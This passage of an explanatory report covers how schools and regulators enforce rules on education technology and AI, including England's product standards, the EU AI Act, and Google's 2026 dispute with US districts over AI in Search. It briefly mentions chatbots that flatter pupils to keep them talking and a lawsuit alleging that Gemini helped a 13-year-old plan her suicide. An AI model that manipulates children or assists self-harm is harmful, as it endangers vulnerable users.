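Personal accounts are the more urgent problem, because the school remains responsible for the data. Once European schools become aware of a data breach that puts people at risk, they generally have 72 hours to tell the regulator. If a teacher has pasted a child's special needs assessment into the wrong chatbot, the school needs her to report it the same day. She is more likely to do so if the policy treats promptly reported breaches as mistakes to fix, and less likely to use the wrong chatbot if the approved one works well. Monitoring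 staff more closely might find more breaches, but it would also collect the kind of data on teachers that unions want to bargain over.

### Who can act against a vendor

Vendors face several kinds of rule at once, and different people enforce each.

| Type of rule | Who can act on a breach | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|
| List of approved products | School authority | Removal from the list |
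| Certificate or voluntary pledge | The body that runs it | Removal, with publicity |
| Contract, such as the AFT's rider | The parties | Ending the contract, damages |
| England's product safety standards | Schools, by refusing to buy | None in the standards themselves |
| Privacy law | Regulators and, in the US, state attorneys general | Fines and orders to change or stop |
| EU AI Act | National authorities | Fines and removal from the market |

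Lists of approved products are the fastest way to enforce guidelines. New York City got a handful of companies to switch off AI features without going to court. But approval doesn't cover later updates, as Adobe's image generator showed.

Contract remedies have a different weakness, which is that a right to damages is worth little if the vendor goes bankrupt. Los Angeles Unified signed a contract worth up to $6 million with a start-up, AllHere, for a chatbot called Ed. The district had paid about half when the company collapsed in 2024, three months after the chatbot launched. Prosecutors later charged AllHere's founder with defrauding investors.

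A certificate is reliable only if the certifier does the checks. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission took action against TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites, for skipping its promised yearly reviews in more than 1,000 cases. Parents who saw the seal on those sites had no way to know that the reviews had been skipped. TRUSTe paid $200,000.

The Illuminate Education data breach shows how a voluntary pledge compares with a law. Around the end of 2021, an intruder used a former employee's still-active login to reach the records of millions of American pupils. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, removed Illuminate from its Student Privacy Pledge in August 2022, the first time it had removed any company. The Forum has since retired the pledge. In November 2025, the attorneys general of New York, California and Connecticut reached a $5.1 million settlement with Illuminate. Removal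 from the pledge came within months but harmed only Illuminate's reputation, while the financial penalty came almost four years after the breach, when many of the pupils had left school.

Federal enforcement has also had mixed results. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission obtained a $6 million penalty against Edmodo, an online classroom platform, for collecting children's data without proper consent under COPPA, but suspended it because Edmodo could not pay. FERPA, the law on education records, applies to schools and not directly to their suppliers. Its main sanction is the loss of federal funding, which is so drastic that officials have relied on persuasion instead. The Supreme Court decided in 2002 that individuals cannot sue under FERPA.

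European regulators sometimes act against the school authority as well. In July 2022 Denmark's data protection authority banned schools in the town of Helsingør from using Google's Chromebooks and Workspace software because the municipality had not properly assessed the risks to pupils. It suspended the ban within two months, after the disruption became obvious. In January 2024 it ordered 53 municipalities to either stop passing pupils' data to Google for some of the company's own purposes or change the terms. This put pressure on Google through its customers, but it also left the schools with the legal risk for a contract they had little power to rewrite.

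None of these cases was about generative AI, but they are still the best guide to how privacy law would work against a chatbot vendor. Based on these cases, enforcement would be slow and would come mostly after a leak.

### England's product standards

England's Department for Education has gone further than most governments in describing what a safe product does. In January 2025 it published expectations for generative AI products in schools, and a year later it revised them as product safety standards. The first version covered filtering, monitoring, security, privacy, intellectual property, testing and governance. For example, a product should keep filtering harmful content throughout a long conversation and alert a supervisor when a pupil tries to access it. The revision added sections on children's cognitive and emotional development, mental health and manipulation, so a product that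 flatters pupils to keep them talking would not meet the standards.

These standards are more useful to a purchaser than a principle such as "put safety first", because a school can test a product against some of them. They are much less useful after a breach, because they create no fines and no licence that officials could revoke. Schools in England must by law take account of the department's safeguarding guidance, which refers to the AI standards, so an inspector or a court could ask why a school had ignored them. The vendor doesn't have to answer for ignoring them unless it has also broken data protection law, consumer law or its contract.

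The department could close part of this gap fairly cheaply by testing popular products itself and publishing the results. Otherwise, thousands of schools each have to run the same checks or rely on the vendors' marketing.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has penalties, but most of its rules for schools do not apply yet. The Act bans some uses outright, and since February 2025 schools and vendors may not use AI to infer pupils' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A camera system intended to measure boredom is therefore illegal.

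Four uses in education count as "high-risk":

- deciding who gets into a school or course
- evaluating what pupils have learned, including when the result steers their further learning
- assessing what level of education somebody should receive
- monitoring pupils for forbidden behaviour during tests

A chatbot that explains fractions is not high-risk until somebody uses it to decide which pupils move up a set. Software that watches pupils during an online exam is high-risk. A detector that checks homework may not be, because homework is not clearly a test, but the detector can harm a pupil just as much.

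Vendors of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, document how the system works, design it so that people can oversee it, and register it in an EU database. Schools that use one will have to follow the instructions, assign a competent person to oversee it and tell the people affected. These duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendment that the EU's legislators agreed in May 2026 delayed them until 2 December 2027.

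Once they apply, national authorities will be able to fine a vendor up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and take a product off the market. Each country decides whether its public bodies, including state schools, can be fined. A parent will be able to complain to the authority, and a pupil affected by a significant decision will be able to ask for an explanation of the part AI played in it. That is more than parents get from the AFT's contract or England's standards. However, vendors of educational systems will check their own compliance before they sell, without an outside assessor, so a bad grading system may still go unnoticed until it produces a run of strange grades.

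### Google ties search to AI

The autumn dispute between Google and American school districts was about a more basic problem than any of these. The districts had made a rule, but the product had no setting that matched it.

The Associated Press report *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey, 2026) states that Google said in August it had turned on its Gemini chatbot for many of the pupils who use Google Classroom, its system for setting and collecting work. Weeks later, New York and Los Angeles announced their moratoriums. On 28 October, *Hawley, Blumenthal Press Google on AI Risks in Schools* (Keith, 2026) reported that a Republican and a Democratic senator had asked Google to explain its research.

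On 3 November, Google reversed its August decision. In *Designing responsible AI for learning* (Phillips, 2026), it promised schools new controls that would keep Gemini, the research tool Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Classroom and Google Search off for pupils until an administrator turned them on. This helped small districts that had not found the setting to turn these tools off.

The problem was Google Search, which now includes AI Overviews, generated summaries at the top of the results page, and AI Mode, which works like a chatbot. Chris Phillips, who runs Google's education business, told reporters that schools wanting no AI "have the choice to not have Search on at all", according to LA School Report's *New AI ‘Ultimatum’ Sparks Concern Over Google’s Power in California Schools* (2026). Google then clarified that a school could turn off Gemini and keep Search, but AI Overviews and AI Mode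 would remain in Search.

A district would therefore have these options, going by LA School Report and by Ross (2026), in *How Will Google’s New AI Search Policy Affect Schools?*, an educator's newsletter:

- leave Search off, in which case pupils see a message that it is unavailable
- turn Search on with AI Overviews and open-ended AI chat
- turn Search on with Guided Learning, a new mode that takes pupils through a problem in steps instead of answering it

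No option gives pupils just a list of links. The changes affect only accounts that schools manage, and districts that refuse would lose Search but keep Classroom, Docs and Drive. Google planned to start in early 2027, so no district had lost Search by early December.

### Google's account

Google said that the change gave schools the extra control they had asked for, and that it shared parents' worry about pupils using AI to "shortcut" their work. It offered Guided Learning in response to the complaint about instant answers. On a version of Search without AI, Phillips told The New York Times that Search and AI were "deeply integrated", and Ortutay and colleagues report that Google says they are impossible to separate.

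This is partly persuasive, since search engines have used machine learning to rank results for years. But schools only wanted to stop a generated summary from appearing on the page, which is a much smaller request than removing machine learning from search. Ross points out that deep integration explains why Google would rather not offer such a version, but doesn't show that it can't. Hundreds of Google employees signed a petition asking the company to let schools turn off the AI "without disrupting their ability to use search as a whole".

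Tracy Pizzo, who worked at Google for more than a decade until 2022, suggested a legal motive for the cutoff to NPR's *Why is Google cutting off Search from AI-free schools?* (2026). Publishers had sued Google over AI Overviews under competition law, and their argument depended on Search and the summaries being separate products. A judge had recently dismissed the cases after treating the two, in Pizzo's account, as one integrated product. An off switch for schools would be evidence that they can be separated. The competition lawyers NPR consulted were not fully convinced but didn't rule out this motive, and Google did not answer questions about it. A simpler explanation is that Google wants pupils to get used to its AI, but neither explanation is proved.

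### Los Angeles blocks the summaries

Parents in Chicago protested Google's AI school policy (Eng, 2026), and the AFT collected signatures from teachers and families for *Tell Google to stop forcing AI into classrooms*. New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, accused the company of using "its monopoly power to force AI into our public schools". Hank Thiele, an Illinois superintendent who has worked with Google Classroom for almost two decades and wants his pupils to learn about AI, told NPR that the policy may have badly damaged schools' trust in the company.

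*How are schools responding to Google’s AI Search controversy?* (Merod, 2026) reports that at a meeting of the Los Angeles school board's AI committee on 13 November, board member Kelly Gonez called Google's announcement a "very cynical effort to really hold school districts hostage". Members of the parents' group Schools Beyond Screens LA also spoke. By the following Monday, AI Overviews had disappeared from searches on the district's devices.

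The district did not announce the block. Parents discovered it by sending each other videos of their children's laptop screens, and officials confirmed it when campaigners asked, describing it as temporary. The district had already disabled AI Mode for pupils at the start of the school year, and it apparently used another company's software to remove the summaries. Fairfax County in Virginia has developed browser plug-ins that do the same.

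So schools could enforce their rule without Google's help, but the method is awkward because software that hides part of a web page generally has to recognise that part first. If Google redesigns the page, the summaries may come back until somebody updates the filter. A district with Los Angeles's technical staff can manage this, but a rural district with one technician may not hear about the problem until a pupil mentions it.

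A district can also stop using a company's products. Jack Kelanic, the Los Angeles district's chief information officer, drew applause when he said, "We can change the default search engine literally overnight." He is right about search, which the district could switch at no cost, and rival companies would notice half a million new users. But some rivals have AI features of their own, so the district would first have to check their settings and privacy terms. Replacing the Chromebooks and Google Classroom would take years.

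### Asking regulators and judges

On 1 December the argument reached Washington and a courtroom in Texas. According to Keierleber, 39 Democrats in Congress signed a letter asking the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Google. The letter, quoted in ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026), accuses Google of using its dominance in search to get Guided Learning into classrooms ahead of competing AI tutors. It also objects that Google is treating pupils as "guinea pigs" for a product it is still refining.

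The charge about competing tutors is the shrewder part. If Search and AI Overviews count as one product, it is hard to argue that Google forces schools to take AI Overviews to get Search. Guided Learning, however, competes in a separate market, against companies that have no search engine to bundle with their tutors. It is unknown whether regulators will take this up, since a request from members of Congress does not oblige them to open a case. Competition cases against Google have also taken years.

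On the same day, parents from eight states filed a class action in federal court. They want an order to "eliminate" Gemini from Google's education products and are not seeking money. Google replied, according to ABC News, that schools already control the technology in their classrooms and that it would review the claims. In early November, a North Carolina family filed a narrower suit, alleging that Gemini helped their 13-year-old daughter plan her suicide on a school-issued Chromebook. That suit may eventually matter more, because a court can examine what a product did to one child without deciding what every school should use.

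### Rules that depend on a supplier's settings

A school board can forbid pupils to use generative AI, as two of the largest did in September, but it doesn't choose which settings appear in the administrator's console. If the supplier offers only "all" or "nothing", the school can't buy a product that allows search but blocks AI, even if that is the board's policy.

The usual enforcement tools would not have helped much. An approved list lets a district remove a product, but in this case that means losing Search, which is the penalty Google had already set. Privacy law covers the handling of data, so an AI summary can comply with it and still do a pupil's thinking for him. The AFT's contract excludes search tools, and Google hasn't signed it. The EU AI Act would not treat a search summary as high-risk.

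Mir (2026), in *Google Forcing AI on Students Is BS*, a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that everyone deserves controls they can set once and forget. A legislature could apply this to schools by requiring any company that sells to them to deliver new AI features switched off and to let schools refuse those features without losing anything they already had. A district could put the same two conditions in its next contract for laptops or classroom software, where it is paying and the supplier has business to lose.

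A software company will probably refuse a request from a single school district, but Dutch schools won concessions from Google in 2021 by negotiating together. An assessment had found serious privacy risks in Google's education software, and the country's data protection authority warned schools to stop using it before the new school year unless Google addressed those risks. Two cooperatives, SURF and SIVON, negotiated for universities and schools across the country, and that July Google agreed to limit what it did with their data. American districts have so far had neither a regulator's deadline nor a joint negotiator, but New York and Los Angeles, which together teach well over a million pupils, could begin by making a joint request to Google.
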